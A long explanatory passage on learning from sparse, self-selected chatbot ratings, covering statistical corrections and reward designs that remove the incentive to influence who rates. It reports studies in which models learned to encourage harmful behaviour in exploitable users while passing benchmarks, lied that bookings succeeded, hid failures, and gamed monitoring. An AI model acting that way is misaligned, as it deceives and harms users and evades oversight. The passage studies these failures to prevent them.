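The method failed in the news simulation. When the researchers combined it with selection, it had no clear effect on how fast or how far the audience changed. Without selection, it mainly slowed learning. The researchers think the method doesn't suit this setting because the copies of the service diverge, so the best recommendations for one audience may be wrong for another. A company that rotated chatbot versions among groups of real users could have the same problem, since each version would get an audience that earlier versions had already changed.

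### Users whom a model treats differently

A model may also learn to treat some of its current users differently because of how they rate. Williams and colleagues tested this with a simulated therapy chatbot whose users describe problems such as gambling, drinking or an urge to steal. Most users rate sound advice highly, but a minority, whom the researchers call gameable, give high scores when the chatbot encourages the harmful behaviour.

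Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise and encourage them, while still behaving properly with almost everyone else. In the main experiment, the model could read a short description of each user, and the descriptions of gameable users suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot.

Even an arbitrary cue was enough for the model to target gameable users. In a follow-up experiment, half the users were gameable, and their descriptions differed from the others' only in favourite colour. The model learned to encourage users who liked red and not those who liked blue. In another experiment, both groups started with identical messages, so the model had to work out who was gameable during the conversation. It made many mistakes, but it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others.

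On standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, the model trained with 2% gameable users did no worse than the original, so average scores would not have revealed the problem. A developer would have had to look at conversations with the affected users to find it.

The simulated users could not decline to rate. Another language model scored every response from 1 to 10 on the user's behalf, and the researchers trained on the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. They chose this method because language models were very bad at following instructions to give feedback only occasionally.

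Seven-eighths of the conversations therefore had no direct effect on training, much like unrated conversations. But a fixed cut-off excluded them, rather than users choosing not to rate. If the model had persuaded half of its unhappy users not to complain, other low-scoring conversations would have replaced theirs, and the number of thumbs-down would have stayed the same. The experiment shows that a model can learn to target users according to the ratings they give, but it doesn't test whether a model can learn to influence which users give ratings.

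In *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026), one type of simulated user has a 20% chance of giving no feedback. That user still gives feedback far more often than Meta's users do.

With voluntary ratings, the influence of a small group would depend on how often its members rate. If gameable users made up 2% of the population but rated ten times as often as everyone else, they would provide about 17% of the ratings. If they hardly ever rated, exploiting them would earn the model little reward. To estimate the risk, a developer would need to know how often these users rate as well as how many there are.

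Another experiment by Williams and colleagues is more relevant to timing. A chatbot tried to book a ticket or a table, but the booking tool always failed, and the user couldn't see the error. Users gave low scores when the chatbot admitted the failure, so it learned not to admit it. Often it said the booking had succeeded. Other times it asked for more details, as if it hadn't tried yet, or suggested that the trip might not be a good idea.

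The researchers then used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The chatbot stopped lying about bookings but more often talked users out of making them. This kept the failure out of the responses that users scored, as Composer did by putting off risky edits.

### Moments, moods and users compared

The evidence is strongest for effects on the timing of a chatbot's behaviour. Meta's heart study compared versions that differed only in the weight given to hearts in training, and goodbyes became more common as the weight rose. Nie and colleagues found the same clustering of ratings at farewells in another product. Composer learned to postpone edits that might reduce its reward, although that reward came from users' behaviour rather than ratings. Together, these cases make it likely that training on voluntary ratings can change when a chatbot asks questions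 and when it tries to end a conversation. However, nobody has shown that early goodbyes made people more willing to give a heart.

The evidence about moods is weaker. Training on hearts made Meta's chatbot more cheerful, and hearts rose most in emotional conversations. But none of the studies recorded how users felt, and a cheerful response may simply be better for someone who wants company. It helps to have a second measure that doesn't depend on mood. In a live test of Composer, Jackson and colleagues found that users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages and that the agent's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the code. The first result alone wouldn't show that users were happier, but the second makes a real improvement more plausible. Meta's live test of hearts had no comparable measure.

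The evidence about which users rate is weakest, because it comes almost entirely from simulations that left out the decision to rate. Krueger and colleagues simulated people leaving a service, and Williams and colleagues simulated people who always gave a score. The experiments make it plausible that a model could learn to recognise and encourage frequent raters, but no one has published a test for this in a live chatbot. This behaviour would be harder to detect than a goodbye, which anyone can find by searching the chatbot's responses. A company would need to know how satisfied people who never rate were to find out whether a model was neglecting them.

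## Estimating satisfaction from self-selected ratings

Suppose a company has paused training its model and only wants to know how satisfied people are with it. It has the log from the earlier example, with 14 thumbs-up, 18 thumbs-down and 968 unrated conversations. True satisfaction is 70%, but the company doesn't know that.

### What the counts allow

The number of satisfied users among the 1,000 could range from 14, if everyone who left no rating was dissatisfied, to 982, if all of them were satisfied. Without any assumption about who rates, the log shows only that the satisfaction rate is between 1.4% and 98.2%. Economists call limits like these Manski bounds, after Charles Manski.

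The distance between the bounds equals the share of conversations without a rating, which is 96.8% in this example. It shrinks only if a larger share of conversations is rated, however many conversations the company collects. If users rated ten times as often, with satisfied users rating 20% of the time and dissatisfied users 60%, the bounds would run from 14% to 82%. At the rates real chatbots get, the bounds for any two versions will overlap almost completely, so the company can't tell which version satisfies more people.

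Assumptions about who rates can narrow the range. If the company assumes that dissatisfied users are at least as likely to rate as satisfied ones, satisfaction can't be below the 44% found in the ratings. If it also assumes that dissatisfied users are at most six times as likely to rate, satisfaction can't be above 82%. Nothing in the log supports either assumption, but reporting a range shows how much the estimate depends on them.

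### Weighting each rating

Inverse propensity weighting produces a single figure instead of a range. It counts each rating in proportion to one divided by its rating propensity, so a thumbs-up from someone who had a 2% chance of rating stands for 50 conversations. With N conversations, and p for the propensity in each one, the estimate of satisfaction is

(1/N) × Σ RY/p

An unrated conversation adds nothing, because R is 0. A conversation with propensity p is rated with probability p, and its rating is then weighted by 1/p, so on average it contributes its true value.

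In the example, the thumbs-up represent 14/0.02 = 700 satisfied users, and the thumbs-down represent 18/0.06 = 300 dissatisfied users. Estimated satisfaction is therefore 70%, which is correct.

Schnabel and colleagues also describe a self-normalised version, which divides by the total of the weights instead of by N:

(Σ RY/p) / (Σ R/p)

This version has a small bias, but it needs only the ratio between the propensities. If the company thought they were 4% and 12%, the first formula would give 35% and the second would still give 70%. The second also has a smaller standard error. With so few ratings, it is about 7 percentage points in the example, compared with about 18.5 for the first.

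The company doesn't know the 2% and 6% rates, though, only that users rated 3.2% of conversations overall. If it uses that figure for everyone, the thumbs-up stand for 437.5 conversations and the thumbs-down for 562.5, which gives the same 44% as the plain average. Weighting helps only if the propensities reflect whatever makes people rate. It worked for the phones and computers in the first section because the device explained the whole difference: 40/0.10 + 6/0.02 = 700.

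### Two chances to be right

The doubly robust estimator adds a prediction. Let m be the predicted satisfaction for a conversation, based on what the company has recorded. The estimate is

(1/N) × Σ [m + R(Y − m)/p]

The doubly robust estimator starts with a predicted rating for every conversation, then uses the actual ratings to correct the predictions' errors. It weights each actual rating by the inverse of its propensity, the estimated probability that the user would rate that conversation. The estimate is right on average if either the predictions or the propensities are right.

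In the phone and computer example, suppose the company knows the propensities but wrongly predicts 70% satisfaction on both devices. Correcting the predictions with the ratings adds 50 satisfied users on computers and removes 50 on phones, which gives the true counts of 400 and 300. If the company instead correctly predicts 80% on computers and 60% on phones but uses one propensity of 6% for everyone, the corrections cancel out on each device and the overall estimate is again 70%.

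With voluntary ratings, both parts can easily fail together because the company learns them from the same log. In the main example, it would predict 44% satisfaction from the ratings and use a propensity of 3.2%. The correction would be zero, so the estimate would remain 44%.

### What worked for songs and coats

Schnabel and colleagues brought these weights into research on recommender systems in 2016. In their first test, they filled every gap in a set of film ratings so that they could calculate the true error of any predictions, then hid about 95% of the ratings, mostly low ones. One set of predictions was off by 0.102 stars on average and another by 0.026. On the visible ratings alone, the errors appeared to be 0.011 and 0.173, which made the worse set look better. Weighting the visible ratings with the true propensities recovered both correct figures.

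They then trained models on real volunteered ratings and tested them on people's ratings of randomly assigned items. On the LaunchCast songs, weighting cut the mean squared error from 1.89 to 0.99. They also asked 290 crowdworkers to shop for a coat online and then rate 24 coats they had looked at and 16 random ones. Weighting reduced the error on the coat ratings only from 1.20 to 1.09.

The researchers estimated propensities differently in the two tests. For the coats, they predicted who would rate what from recorded facts such as a shopper's age and the type of coat. For the songs, they let the propensity depend on the number of stars and estimated it using 5% of the ratings of assigned songs (about 2,700). The data sets differ in other ways too, so this may not explain the whole gap. But the more impressive result, for the songs, relied on ratings that listeners had not chosen to give,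 and a log of voluntary thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings doesn't include any of those.

When ratings are rare, each one carries a huge weight. A heart with a propensity of 0.1% counts 1,000 times, and if the company mistakenly estimates the propensity at 0.01%, it counts 10,000 times. In *StableDR*, Li and colleagues prove that as estimated propensities approach zero, the bias and variance of both estimators can grow without limit. Their remedy normalises the weights so that no rating can count for more than the total. It also chooses the propensities so that the weighted average of the predicted errors over rated items matches the average over all items. This keeps the estimator doubly robust and limits the damage from tiny propensities, but the propensities still depend only on recorded information.

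The other problem is hidden causes such as mood. Li's *PUID* repeats an earlier theorem that both estimators are biased if something unrecorded affects both the rating and the decision to rate, even if the company has perfectly estimated the propensity given everything on record. One response is to assume that hidden causes change the true weights by no more than some factor, much like the limit of six above, and to train against the worst case within that range. *PUID* sets a separate limit for each user and item, and assumes that hidden causes matter little where the recorded facts already predict well who rates. This assumption is doubtful when ratings are rare. If 97% of conversations go unrated, always predicting no rating is right 97% of the time, but a hidden cause can still triple the propensity.

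### Two counts and three unknowns

A better formula can't fix this, because the log doesn't contain the answer. With satisfaction q and propensities s and d, as in the reward formulas, the expected counts are

thumbs-up = Nqs

thumbs-down = N(1 − q)d

The company knows N and the two counts and has to work out q, s and d. The number of unrated conversations adds no information, because it is N minus the number of ratings. Mahrooghi and colleagues point out for a similar problem that, without further structure, no method can recover the average from the observed data.

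Splitting the log by topic doesn't help by itself, because each topic adds two counts and three unknowns. With 18 topics, there are 36 counts and 54 unknowns.

It does help if users rate in the same way whatever the topic. Suppose half of the 1,000 conversations are about coding, with 9 thumbs-up and 3 thumbs-down, and half are about writing, with 5 and 15. If s and d are the same for both topics, then

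9/s + 3/d = 500

5/s + 15/d = 500

The only solution is s = 2% and d = 6%, so 450 coding users and 250 writing users were satisfied, or 70% of all users.

The equations would give this answer even if the assumption were false. For example, if only 300 coding users were satisfied, and 3% of them rated along with 1.5% of the dissatisfied ones, the counts would be the same but true satisfaction would be 55%. Four counts always fit four unknowns perfectly, so the company couldn't tell from the fit that the assumption was false.

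### Assumptions about how people rate

In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) tested several solutions to this problem on simulated chatbot ratings. They used a public data set in which GPT-4 had scored AI responses from 1 to 10, and counted any response that scored at least 7 as satisfying its user. By that standard, 62.5% of the responses satisfied their users.

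They grouped the prompts by topic with a clustering algorithm, discarded the 49% of the 20,000 responses that it assigned to no topic, and kept 18 topics. A company that did the same would have no estimate of satisfaction for roughly half of its conversations, and people with unusual requests may well be less satisfied than others.

The ratings came from a simulation. In each topic, satisfied users had a 2% to 12% chance of rating a response, and dissatisfied users were up to ten times as likely to rate. Overall, 16.7% of responses got a rating, far more than in any chatbot logs described earlier.

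The plain average put satisfaction at 26%, an error of 36 points. Weighting by each topic's rating rate gave 38%, an error of 25 points. This corrected for differences in rating rates between topics, but not for dissatisfied users rating more within a topic. A model that assumed the same rating propensities for every topic, as in the coding and writing example, overestimated satisfaction at 85%. Letting the propensities vary by topic, with few assumptions about them, lowered the estimate to 30%.

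The most accurate model used priors, which are assumptions about likely values that the data can adjust. The researchers assumed that satisfied users typically rate about 7% of the time and that dissatisfied users are typically about 2.5 times as likely to rate. They made no assumption that specific about satisfaction itself. The model estimated satisfaction at 55%, an error of 8 points, with a 95% interval from 38% to 72%.

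The priors suited the simulation well. The satisfied users' propensities were spread evenly between 2% and 12%, so their mean was exactly the assumed 7%. The researchers also varied how much more often dissatisfied users could rate:

| Error in percentage points, by the highest ratio of dissatisfied to satisfied users' propensity | 1 | 3 | 10 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 2.5 | 18.0 | 36.3 | 43.0 |
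| Weighting by topic | 0.2 | 11.8 | 24.6 | 31.2 |
| Model with priors | 12.5 | 4.4 | 7.7 | 12.9 |
| Guessing 50% without any data | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |

In the first column, where satisfaction has no effect on whether people rate, the model with priors did much worse than the plain average because it corrected for a difference that didn't exist.

The last row isn't from the study. True satisfaction was 62.5% throughout, so a guess of 50% would always have been 12.5 points off. The model's estimate was clearly closer than that guess in two of the four cases and roughly as close in the others. A harder test would change the true satisfaction, to 30% or 90% for example, and check whether the estimate changed accordingly.

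In 50 repeated simulations, the model's 95% intervals always contained the true value, but they were typically about 40 points wide, which is too wide to compare two versions of a chatbot. A simpler model without these priors did far worse, with intervals about 6 points wide that missed the true value all 50 times.

Morandi and Viswanathan suggest that a company can set the priors from its own dashboard. The company would assume that about half of its users are satisfied, then use the ratio of thumbs-down to thumbs-up as the ratio of dissatisfied users' propensity to rate to satisfied users' propensity. In the main example that ratio is 18/14, or about 1.3. But the true odds of satisfaction are the odds among the ratings multiplied by this ratio, and 14/18 × 18/14 is 1, so the estimate is the same 50% the company assumed. Morandi and Viswanathan argue that the method isn't circular, since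 the priors are wide enough to allow for a broad range of satisfaction. Wide priors do make the interval reflect the uncertainty better, but they don't move its middle. Differences between topics could move it, if propensities are similar enough across topics.

A company also can't choose the right model by checking which one best predicts its ratings. The simpler model, which was 26 points off, predicted the rating counts almost as well as the one that was 8 points off.

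### Four hidden groups

A reward model needs an estimate for each response instead of an overall average. Wang and colleagues developed a method called ImplicitRM to get one from signals such as copying, which never show dislike. It sorts users into four groups:

| | Ready to act | Not ready to act |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | A copy in the log | Nothing in the log |
| Dissatisfied | Nothing in the log | Nothing in the log |

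Only the first group is visible, so the method estimates how likely each uncopied response is to belong to each of the others. One small network predicts from the text the chance y that the user is satisfied, and another predicts the chance a that the user is ready to act. For an uncopied response, the chance that the user was satisfied anyway is

y(1 − a) / (1 − ya)

If y is 70% and a is 2%, this comes to 69.6%. The response then counts in training as 69.6% of a satisfied example and 30.4% of a dissatisfied one. The method alternates between updating these shares and updating the two networks.

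Wang and colleagues tested the method on three sets of labelled responses, hiding many of the labels to imitate missing copies. On a safety set, its predictions explained 79% of the variation in the true labels, compared with 75% for the best rival method and 55% for a model that treated every uncopied response as disliked. On the other two sets, its predictions explained 52% and 31% of the variation, again more than any other method tested. A chatbot trained with the resulting reward model also gave safer answers on three benchmarks.

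The paper describes the method as unbiased, but the proof assumes that the estimated chances of belonging to each group are already correct. The log alone can't ensure this, because the copy rate depends only on the product of y and a. A copy rate of 1.4% fits 70% satisfaction with a 2% chance of acting just as well as 20% satisfaction with a 7% chance. Separating y from a requires something else, such as the structure of the networks or information about good answers already in the underlying language model. In most of the experiments, that model was an existing reward model, although the method also beat the simplest approach with ordinary language models.

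The derivation also assumes that, for a given text, satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to act. If that were true of thumbs ratings, a company wouldn't need the four groups, because the share of thumbs-up for each kind of response would already be correct.

The simulation breaks this assumption by making dissatisfied users half as ready to act as satisfied ones. This does no harm here, because dissatisfied users never leave a signal, however ready they are to act. A more serious limitation is that every satisfied user has the same chance of leaving a signal, whatever the response, so the experiments don't include the difference between factual answers and open-ended chat that the method is meant to handle. They also make signals far more common than real hearts or thumbs, with at least 10% of satisfied users leaving one.

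### Shadow variables

Another approach uses a shadow variable, which is recorded for every user. This variable is related to satisfaction but unrelated to whether a user rates, among users who are equally satisfied.

Suppose a coding assistant's company can see whether each user kept the code until the next day. It now has 100,000 conversations, with 1,400 thumbs-up and 1,800 thumbs-down. Of the users who gave a thumbs-up, 90% kept the code, and of those who gave a thumbs-down, 30% did. Among all users, 72% kept it. If people who don't rate treat good and bad code as raters do, then

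0.9q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.72

and q is 70%. The company never had to estimate a propensity.

*Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs* (Wei, Qu and Miao, 2026) applies this idea to a series of decisions, each followed by a reward that may go unrecorded. The shadow variable is the next state, the situation recorded after each decision. The method learns a "bridge function" from the cases with a recorded reward. This function assigns each next state a number that averages out to the true reward. In the coding example, kept code would get 7/6 and discarded code −1/2. Neither number makes sense as one person's satisfaction, but satisfied users average 0.9 × 7/6 − 0.1 × 1/2 = 1, dissatisfied users average 0, and everyone together averages 0.7.

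The method works only if every reward level has some chance of appearing in the records and the next state varies enough to tell the levels apart. For example, whether users keep their code can distinguish satisfied users from dissatisfied ones, but it has only two possible values, so it can't distinguish five different star ratings.

Wei and colleagues tested the method in simulations and on hospital records of 13,943 patients with sepsis. The records were complete, so they deleted 20% to 80% of the rewards, depending on their size. The method's estimates stayed close to those from the complete records, while the other methods' errors grew as more rewards went missing.

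The hospital test was easy, though. The reward was the improvement in a patient's organ failure score, and the patient's recorded state included that score, so subtracting the scores before and after a treatment gave the missing reward. A chatbot log has nothing that reveals satisfaction so directly, and far more than 80% of its ratings are missing.

It is also hard to find a variable that has nothing else to do with rating. The user's next message doesn't qualify, because people tend to give hearts and thumbs-up just before they leave. Even among equally satisfied users, those who rate are therefore less likely to send another message. Whether users keep the code is more promising, but dissatisfied users who complain may be angrier than those who don't, and quicker to delete the code. If the dissatisfied users who don't rate keep their code 50% of the time instead of 30%, the calculation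 gives about 79% satisfaction instead of 70%. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that hidden causes of missing rewards could bias their estimates, and suggest testing how much the results change when the assumptions fail.

### AI judges

An AI model can estimate from each conversation whether the user was satisfied. This avoids self-selection because every conversation gets a rating, but the model's estimates may not match users' own judgments.

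Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, collected complaints from real conversations and had AI models revise the responses, once with the complaint and once without it. The larger model fixed the problem in 89% of cases when it saw the complaint and 70% when it didn't. The smaller model's rates were 53% and 26%.

A strong AI judge then compared the two revisions without seeing the complaint. When only the revision based on the complaint had fixed the problem, the judge preferred it 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one, so it apparently missed what the user had noticed.

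The same AI model, this time shown the complaint, had also decided which revisions fixed the problem. It agreed only weakly with human annotators on real conversations, but much more closely on a second set of responses in which the researchers had planted errors. On that second set, the judge chose the corrected response 55% of the time for the larger model and 81% for the smaller one, so the weakness is real but varies a good deal.

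Errors on single responses could still cancel out in an average, but a company would have to check that they do. Such errors also affect the evidence on other corrections, because the "true" satisfaction in Morandi and Viswanathan's experiment was a GPT-4 score.

A judge is more useful as the prediction in a doubly robust estimate. Suppose 700 of 1,000 users are satisfied, and the judge approves all of their conversations but also mistakenly approves 100 of the other 300. Its approvals then give a satisfaction estimate of 80%. If the company asks 100 randomly chosen users whether they were satisfied, about 70 will say yes, while the judge will have approved about 80 of their conversations. The company subtracts this 10-point difference from the judge's 80% and gets about 70%.

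The voluntary ratings can't replace that random sample. Among the 32 raters, the judge would approve the 14 satisfied users and 6 of the 18 dissatisfied ones, overstating satisfaction by about 19 points. Subtracting that from 80% gives 61%, which is too low because the volunteers include too many of the people the judge gets wrong.

*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) works out this combination for websites that rank models by asking people to compare two responses. The method relies less on the judge when the judge predicts people's choices poorly, so in large samples adding the judge never makes the ranking less precise. In synthetic experiments, it cut the cost of evaluation by up to 53%. The paper also proves that, unless the judge is perfect, the website has to keep choosing some comparisons at random. The method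 requires the website to know the probability of choosing each comparison, and it assumes that everyone answers. Voluntary ratings meet neither condition, but a company can meet the first by choosing whom to ask.

### Asking a random sample

A follow-up sample supplies what the log lacks. The company picks 100 of the 968 unrated conversations at random and asks those users whether they were satisfied. If everyone answers, about 71 will say yes. The estimate is then

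(14 + 0.71 × 968) / 1,000 = 70%

with a margin of error of about 8 points. It needs no assumption about who leaves ratings. On a service with millions of conversations, 1,000 answers would bring the margin down to about 3 points, however rare the voluntary ratings were.

The company can also estimate the propensities from the sample. If about 701 users were satisfied and 14 of them gave a thumbs-up, then s is 2%. If 18 of the other 299 gave a thumbs-down, then d is 6%. The company could use these figures to weight its ordinary ratings for a while, as Schnabel and colleagues did using a small part of the assigned songs.

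Many people won't answer the follow-up question, and those who do have selected themselves too. Suppose 60 of the 100 reply: 38 of the 71 satisfied users and 22 of the 29 dissatisfied ones. If the company treats them as typical, it will estimate satisfaction at 63%. That is too low, but much closer than 44%, because dissatisfied users were only about 1.4 times as likely as satisfied ones to reply, instead of three times as likely.

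The follow-up survey also narrows the bounds. If none of the 40 users who didn't reply were satisfied, overall satisfaction would be about 38%, and if all of them were, it would be about 77%. That range is 39 points wide, before allowing for sampling error, compared with 97 for the original log. A follow-up survey that few people answered would be only slightly better than the original thumbs ratings. If only 5 of the 100 had replied, the range would still be about 92 points wide.

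The company could then randomly pick 10 of the 40 people who didn't respond and offer to pay them for an answer. If all 10 reply, about 8 will be satisfied, which suggests that about 32 of the 40 are. Adding the 38 satisfied people from the first round gives an overall estimate of 70 out of 100, or 70%. This estimate is imprecise because 10 people is a small sample, but the remaining error comes mostly from chance rather than self-selection.

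Forcing everyone to answer, for example by blocking the screen until they do, can lead some users to tap at random to get rid of the question. If a fifth did so, 70% satisfaction would show up as 66%. A question that appears only when people next open the app would miss those who have stopped using it, so an email or a prompt at the end of the conversation would reach a better sample.

The propensities estimated from a follow-up sample are also specific to the model version those users talked to. A new version may make people more or less willing to rate, so the company would have to draw another sample before it could trust the old weights.

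## Removing the incentive to influence who rates

A follow-up sample gives a company the correct rating propensities for the model version it sampled. Suppose the company uses them to weight ordinary ratings, turns the result into a reward and resumes training. Each thumbs-up counts 1/0.02 = 50 times and each thumbs-down 1/0.06, or about 17 times, so the normalised estimate of satisfaction starts at the correct 70%. As training continues, the model can raise its reward by changing how often satisfied or dissatisfied users rate, which makes the weights wrong.

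### Old weights and a new model

If the model halves the number of complaints, the nine remaining thumbs-down represent 150 dissatisfied users instead of 300. The estimate rises to 700/850, or 82%, which is higher than the 80% that a model satisfying 80% of users would score, even though satisfaction is still 70%.

| | True satisfaction | Positive share | Estimate with old weights |
|---|---|---|---|
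| Start | 70% | 44% | 70% |
| Satisfaction raised to 80% | 80% | 57% | 80% |
| Dissatisfied users' propensity halved to 3% | 70% | 61% | 82% |
| Satisfied users' propensity raised to 3% | 70% | 54% | 78% |

The last two columns rank the four versions in the same order because fixed weights multiply the odds of a thumbs-up by the same number for every version, here 3. Fixed weights can therefore never change which version wins. They correct the company's estimate at the start of training but leave the incentive to influence who rates unchanged.

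The other estimators have the same weakness. Without normalisation, the number of complaints doesn't affect the weighted estimate, but the estimate reaches an impossible 105% if satisfied users' propensity to rate rises to 3%. A doubly robust estimate that predicts 70% for every conversation gives 80.5% when complaints halve and 80% when satisfaction really improves. An accurate prediction for each new response would prevent this error, but a prediction learned from the ratings has the same bias as the ratings.

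Old propensities can still be used after the policy changes if they are estimated separately for each kind of response. Wei and colleagues' method for evaluating a new policy on old records lets the chance of a missing reward depend on the action taken, so a complaint-suppressing reply could have its own propensity. But the old policy must have tried that reply often enough. Their error bound holds only if there is a limit on how much more often the new policy chooses any action than the old one did, and that limit must approach equality at later steps. Training tends to break this condition because it can make a rare reply common.

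### Rewarding the worst case

A cautious company might reward the lowest satisfaction rate consistent with the log. If it assumes nothing about who rates, that rate is the share of conversations with a thumbs-up, or 1.4%. But this is the same as the thumbs-up-only reward, and getting more happy users to rate can raise it more than satisfying everyone would.

If we assume that dissatisfied users are at least as likely to rate as satisfied ones, the worst case for the share of satisfied users rises to the share of ratings that are positive, 44%. But training can make this assumption false. If the model cuts dissatisfied users' chance of rating from 6% to 1%, the log contains 14 thumbs-up and 3 thumbs-down, and the calculated worst case is 82%, well above the true 70%.

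Wei and colleagues make a related criticism, saying that methods that penalise missing rewards can move an evaluation away from the true reward. A pessimistic estimate is useful for deciding whether a finished model is good enough, but when it is used as a reward, it still rises if users who would give high ratings choose to rate.

### Judging a model on rewards it may not see

These rewards all depend on which judgements the company sees. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) defines a goal that doesn't depend on which judgements are seen. In an ordinary Markov decision process, an agent repeatedly observes a state, acts and receives a reward, and tries to collect as much reward as possible over time. The monitored version adds the monitor described earlier as a second process with its own states and actions.

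Their example is a household robot that learns from its owner's reactions. If it spills water while the owner is out, it gets no feedback, but the spill is just as bad as if the owner had been watching.

At each step t, the agent sees the state of the environment and the state of the monitor, and takes an action in each. The environment generates a reward r. The monitor then shows the agent

r̂ = M(r, monitor state, monitor action)

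where r̂ is either a number or the symbol ⊥, meaning that the agent sees no reward. The monitor can also give a reward or charge a cost of its own, m. The agent's goal is to maximise the expected value of

Σ γ^(t−1) (r + m)

where γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The sum contains r and not r̂, so hiding a bad reward doesn't improve the total.

For a chatbot, r would be the user's satisfaction. The user's decision to rate would be part of the monitor, and an unrated conversation would produce ⊥. Talking an angry user out of complaining would replace a visible −1 with ⊥ but leave r unchanged, so under this definition of the goal, the model has no incentive to influence who rates.

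The agent still has to learn from what it sees, and Parisi and colleagues showed that the old incentive can easily return. In their nine-cell grid, the goal was worth 1 and penalty cells were worth −10. Being monitored gave a reward of −0.2 per step. An agent that treated ⊥ as 0 walked over the penalty cells without asking for monitoring, then asked for it just before reaching the goal. A chatbot that asks only thankful users for a rating behaves similarly.

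An agent that skipped learning whenever it saw ⊥ always asked to be monitored. When it had to press a button to turn the monitor on, it acted at random while the monitor was off because it never learned in that state.

The method that works in theory replaces each missing reward with the average reward the agent has seen for the same state and action. It leads to an optimal policy if there are finitely many states and actions, the agent can keep returning to all the states, and every reward is visible at least some of the time. The monitor must also be truthful, showing either the true reward or nothing.

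Those conditions don't solve the problem with voluntary ratings. In the grid, each cell has a fixed reward, so the agent can learn it by seeing it once. A chatbot's response satisfies some users and not others, and in the main example 44% of the visible ratings would be positive however long the agent learned. Every rating is truthful, and positive and negative judgements are both sometimes visible, but the agent would estimate that 44% of the users who didn't rate were satisfied. If it then halved complaints, its estimate would rise to 61%. The framework has the right goal, but someone still has to find out what the people who didn't rate thought.

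### Rewards that nobody ever sees

Some users never rate. In a monitored decision process, a reward that the agent can never observe generally makes the problem unsolvable, because the agent can't distinguish the real problem from others in which that reward is higher or lower. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* therefore seeks the best policy for the worst case, in which every reward that the agent can never observe has its lowest possible value.

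In its example, an agent can go right to a snake, up to some gold bars, or left to something it can never see. The unseen thing may be a snake or a treasure worth more than the gold. The agent assumes it is a snake and takes the gold, even if the treasure is there.

Pessimism could also stop the agent from discovering rewards that it would have seen with more effort. The algorithm therefore sets aside some episodes just to look for unseen rewards. In the others, it assumes the worst about rewards it has never seen and is optimistic about those it has seen only a few times. *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) gives an example in which assuming the best about everything unseen fails. The agent keeps collecting a small coin nearby and never learns that a distant one is worth more, because it would have to give up some reward to see either coin's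 value.

The 2025 algorithm came with the first upper limit on how long learning takes in such problems. The limit is proportional to 1/ρ, where ρ is the smallest non-zero chance of seeing a reward. In a small grid where the monitor worked only 5% of the time, the algorithm still found the right policy, but more slowly. If ρ were 0.1%, the rate of Meta's hearts, the limit would be 50 times as high as at 5%.

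Unlike rewarding the lower bound, this pessimism applies only to situations whose reward nobody ever sees, rather than to every unrated conversation. It would still count a chatbot's users who never rate as completely dissatisfied whatever the chatbot did, so the chatbot would gain nothing by serving them better. If some topics never drew ratings, the chatbot would gain by steering conversations away from them.

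A neural network can instead estimate unseen rewards from similar cases. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, simulated a plant-watering robot that saw its rewards only in the left half of a room. It learned to water the plants in the right half about as well as those in the left. The researchers then added cacti to the right half and deducted a point each time the robot watered one. The robot never saw that penalty and watered the cacti about as often as the plants.

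To make a plant-watering robot more cautious, researchers trained 500 reward models that could disagree about unfamiliar plants. In one version, they repeatedly drew ten of these models and improved the robot's policy according to the most pessimistic of the ten. The robot then watered one unfamiliar type of plant less than once per episode, down from about four times, and watered ordinary plants more often than before.

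People who never rate could play the same role for a chatbot as the cacti. This kind of caution helps when the reward models give different results for those people. But 500 models trained on the same self-selected ratings could all produce the same wrong figure, 44%, which would then look safe.

### Holding propensity at a baseline

Another approach leaves the model able to affect who rates but calculates its reward as if it hadn't. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) develops this idea for "delicate" parts of the world, such as people's political beliefs. A good reward for these is hard to specify, and deliberately influencing them can easily do harm.

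A causal graph has arrows from each cause to its effects. For ratings, one path runs from the model's response to the user's satisfaction and then to her rating. Another runs from the response to her willingness to rate and then to whether a rating appears. The model can have an incentive to control her willingness only if a path leads through that willingness to the reward. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) puts the underlying idea as a question: if the agent could choose its effect on one thing separately from its other effects, would that choice matter to it?

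A path-specific objective cuts the second path. It takes the response the model actually gave, but sets willingness to what it would have been under some default behaviour. In symbols, if a is the model's action, ā the default and Z the delicate part of the world, the reward is

U(a, Z(ā)) instead of U(a, Z(a))

Suppose the default is the original model, with propensities of 2% and 6%. Halving complaints would ordinarily raise net thumbs from −4 to +5. With propensities held at the baseline, halving complaints leaves net thumbs at −4, while raising satisfaction to 80% still brings it to +4, so the model gains only from the real improvement.

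A company that keeps the old weights assumes that users' propensities to rate haven't changed, whereas the path-specific objective calculates what the ratings would have been if those propensities had stayed the same. To get −4 from the new log, the company has to convert nine thumbs-down back into 18. To do that, it must know that dissatisfied users' propensity to rate has halved, which it can't learn from the log.

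Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that psychological states are hard to observe, and that experiments can't identify these effects beyond a single step without further assumptions. Their calculations use a simulation, where the programmer can rerun the same events with a different action. So the method looks more practical for a single response than for a long conversation in which each reply affects the user's next message.

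In their simplest test, an agent wants to reach an ice cream, but a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and gets 10 points. With the person's position held at the baseline, the agent takes the long way round and gets 1 point. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent uses the short path. It has no incentive to push the person in or to avoid doing so by accident.

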